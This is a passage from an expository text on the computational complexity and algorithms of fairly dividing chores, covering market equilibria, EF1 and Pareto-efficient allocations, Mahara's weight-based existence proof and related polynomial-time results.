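$$-\ln(1+tx_j)\approx -tx_j+\tfrac12t^2x_j^2,$$

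so the market behaves like a quadratic function. Additional agents and chores adjust its coefficients until they match the given function. An algorithm can then read the solution off the equilibrium wages.

Agents in these markets must earn very different amounts. In the construction of Kroer and colleagues, every agent must earn either 1 or $2^k$. Replacing each agent who must earn $2^k$ with $2^k$ agents who must earn 1 would preserve the equilibria but make the instance exponentially larger. The proof therefore does not show that the problem is hard when everyone earns the same, the case that guarantees no envy.

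| Problem for divisible items | Goods | Bads |
|---|---|---|
| Find an equilibrium with fixed budgets or earnings | Polynomial | CLS-complete |
| Find an equilibrium when agents bring the items themselves | Polynomial | PPAD-hard |
| Decide whether some equilibrium gives nobody an item they value too little (goods) or mind too much (bads) | Polynomial | Strongly NP-hard |

A polynomial-time algorithm can find an exact equilibrium if the number of agents or the number of bads is fixed. When neither is fixed, finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium takes time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, so the hard part is computing an equilibrium to many digits.

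Kroer and colleagues add a case in which the numbers of agents and chores can both grow. Suppose a chore's cost to an agent is a weighted sum of how long it takes and how heavy the work is, and each agent has their own weights. The cost matrix then has *rank* at most two, and their algorithm finds an exact equilibrium in about $nm(n+m)$ steps, or about 1.5 million for 50 agents and 150 chores. It orders the chores from mostly long to mostly heavy, and the agents from those who mind heavy work most, relative to long work, to those who mind it least. Each agent does a consecutive stretch of chores, so the algorithm only has to find where each stretch begins and ends.

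Bads can be treated as goods if each agent must do exactly one unit of work in total. Garg and colleagues point out in their work on matching markets that adding 10 to all of an agent's utilities then raises the value of every possible bundle by 10, which affects neither envy nor efficiency. Finding an envy-free and efficient division in such a market is still PPAD-complete, but a linear program finds one when agents have at most two different sets of values.

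### A substitute objective for whole chores

If chores can't be split, there may be no equilibrium, and the aim becomes an allocation that is EF1 and Pareto efficient. Eckart and colleagues scale each agent's costs to a total of 1 and minimise the sum of the $p$-th powers of the agents' costs. For two agents, this still gives such an allocation when $p\ge2$.

For $p=2$, a single transfer is enough to prove EF1. Let Ann's scaled cost be $x$ and Bob's $y$, and suppose Bob would envy Ann after dropping any one of his bads. If a bad costs him $b$, then $y-b>1-y$, so $b<2y-1$. Among Bob's bads, take the one with the smallest ratio of Ann's cost $a$ to Bob's cost $b$. Bob's bundle would cost Ann $1-x$ in total, so this ratio is at most $k=(1-x)/y$. If Ann takes the bad, the sum of squares changes by

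$$2xa+a^2-2yb+b^2\ \le\ b\,\bigl[\,b(1+k^2)-2(y-kx)\,\bigr].$$

Substituting $x=1-ky$ and $b<2y-1$ shows that the bracket is less than $-(1-k)^2 \le 0$. The transfer therefore lowers the sum, so the allocation was not a minimum.

With three agents, $p=2$ is too small to guarantee EF1. Suppose there are twenty light and twenty heavy chores. A light chore costs Ann 7 and a heavy one costs her 13, while every chore costs Bob and Cara 1. The minimum gives Ann all the light chores, at a cost of 140, and Bob and Cara ten heavy ones each. Dropping a chore would reduce Ann's cost to 133, but Bob's bundle would cost her 130, so the allocation is not EF1. With $p=3$, Ann does eighteen light chores, at a cost of 126, and the allocation is EF1. Eckart and colleagues leave open whether $p=3$ always works for three agents.

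Minimising the sum of squares is NP-hard even for two agents. When Ann and Bob agree on the costs, it means finding the most even split, so the hardness follows by reduction from PARTITION. But a polynomial-time algorithm by Aziz and colleagues finds an EF1 and efficient allocation for any two agents. It adapts *Adjusted Winner*, a procedure that sorts the items by the ratio of the two agents' values and divides the list between them.

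### Prices instead of an objective

For goods, a Nash-optimal allocation is both EF1 and efficient, so an allocation with both properties always exists. For bads, researchers had proved existence only in special cases, such as two or three agents, two cost levels, two types of bad or three types of agent. The best result for all instances guaranteed an efficient allocation in which each agent's cost, after removing two bads from their bundle, is at most twice what any other agent's bundle would cost them.

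Mahara searches for weights instead of allocations. Each agent $i$ has a positive weight $w_i$, and each bad goes to an agent for whom $w_i$ times the cost of the bad is smallest. This smallest value is the bad's *price*. Any such allocation minimises the weighted sum of the agents' costs, so it is Pareto efficient, even compared with divisions that split the bads.

Prices also give a test for fairness. Suppose that removing one bad from Bob's bundle makes its price no higher than the price of Ann's bundle. Bob's weight times his cost equals the price for each bad he has, and is at least the price for every other bad, so his remaining bads cost him no more than Ann's bundle would. An allocation is therefore EF1 if the prices of all its bundles are equal up to one bad.

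Suppose the dishes, laundry and bathroom cost Ann 2, 1 and 3 and Bob 1, 2 and 3. If both have weight 1, Ann does the laundry and Bob the dishes, each at a price of 1. The bathroom has a price of 3 and can go to either. If the weights differ slightly, the person with the lower weight cleans the bathroom and has the more expensive bundle. Only equal weights allow the more expensive bundle to go to either person. Whoever cleans the bathroom, removing it leaves both bundles with a price of 1, so the allocation is EF1.

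The costs are then 1 and 4. No weights lead to the more even split in which Ann cleans the bathroom, Bob does the rest and each has a cost of 3. That split is not efficient if the chores can be divided, because Ann could do the laundry and two thirds of the bathroom for the same cost of 3, and Bob's cost would fall to 2.

With two agents, finding the balancing point means moving one weight up or down. With more agents, Mahara uses the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz lemma, a relative of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For three agents, the possible weights form a triangle. Each point is labelled with every agent who could have the cheapest bundle there, depending on how ties are broken. By the lemma, if every point is labelled with at least one agent whose weight there is positive, then some point is labelled with all three agents.

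Inside the triangle the condition holds because some agent always has the lowest-priced bundle. On the edges, where some agent has weight zero, Mahara replaces each zero with a tiny positive weight. Giving any bad to an agent with a tiny weight then adds far less weighted disutility than giving it to an agent with a large weight, so the agent with the largest weight gets nothing and has the lowest-priced bundle.

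At the point with all the names, each agent has the cheapest bundle in some allocation, but these allocations may differ. Mahara first changes the costs slightly to remove coincidences. At most $n-1$ bads can then go to more than one agent, and every other bad has a fixed owner. An algorithm passes the movable bads along chains of agents, from those with too much to those with no movable bads. It stops within about $n^3$ rounds, once the prices of the bundles are equal up to one bad. If the changes to the costs were small enough, the allocation is also EF1 and Pareto efficient for the original costs.

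The theorem extends to agents with unequal entitlements, and there is always an EF1 allocation that is efficient even compared with divisions that split the bads.

### Finding the allocation

The lemma proves that the right weights exist but gives no fast way to find them. Mahara notes that finding them quickly is the only step missing from a polynomial-time algorithm.

Algorithms for goods adjust prices step by step, which is difficult to do for bads. With goods, raising a price and moving a good both advance the same measure of progress, so the algorithm must eventually stop. With bads, one kind of change can undo the progress made by the other.

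For a fixed number of agents, an algorithm need not search for weights. Mahara uses the method of *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores* to list the patterns of who does what in efficient divisions, of which there are at most $(2m-1)^{n(n-1)/2}$ for $n$ agents and $m$ bads. The algorithm keeps the patterns in which nobody shares a chore and tests each for EF1. For two agents and thirty chores, it examines at most 59 patterns. For the four brothers, the limit is about 42 billion, compared with about $10^{18}$ possible allocations.

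Ebadian, Peters and Shah, and separately Garg, Murhekar and Qin, found polynomial-time algorithms that divide chores fairly and efficiently among any number of agents when every chore has one of two disutilities for each agent, such as 1 for an easy chore and 5 for a hard one. Agents may disagree about which chores are hard. The everyone-works minimum can still be NP-hard to compute in these instances, so a fair and efficient allocation is easier to find than one with the smallest product of disutilities. Kawase and Mahara (2026), in *Fair and Efficient Balanced Allocation for Indivisible Goods*, also list a polynomial-time algorithm for instances with two types of agent, for goods as well as bads.

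Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that always divides goods or bads fairly and efficiently. Barman and colleagues have a pseudo-polynomial one for goods, which is fast when the values are small, but Mahara's proof provides no equivalent for bads.

According to *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Constant-Factor EFX Allocations of Chores* (2026), the gap for bads was still open in November 2026. That paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees approximate fairness but not efficiency. After dropping any one of their bads, each agent finds the rest at most $3+\varepsilon$ times as bad as any other agent's bundle. The best previous factor for a polynomial-time algorithm grew with the square of the number of agents.

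The new algorithm starts from an approximate equilibrium of a market that limits how much the agents can earn from each bad, much as Cole and Gkatzelis's market for goods limits spending. The algorithm does not need an exact equilibrium, but it does not guarantee Pareto efficiency.
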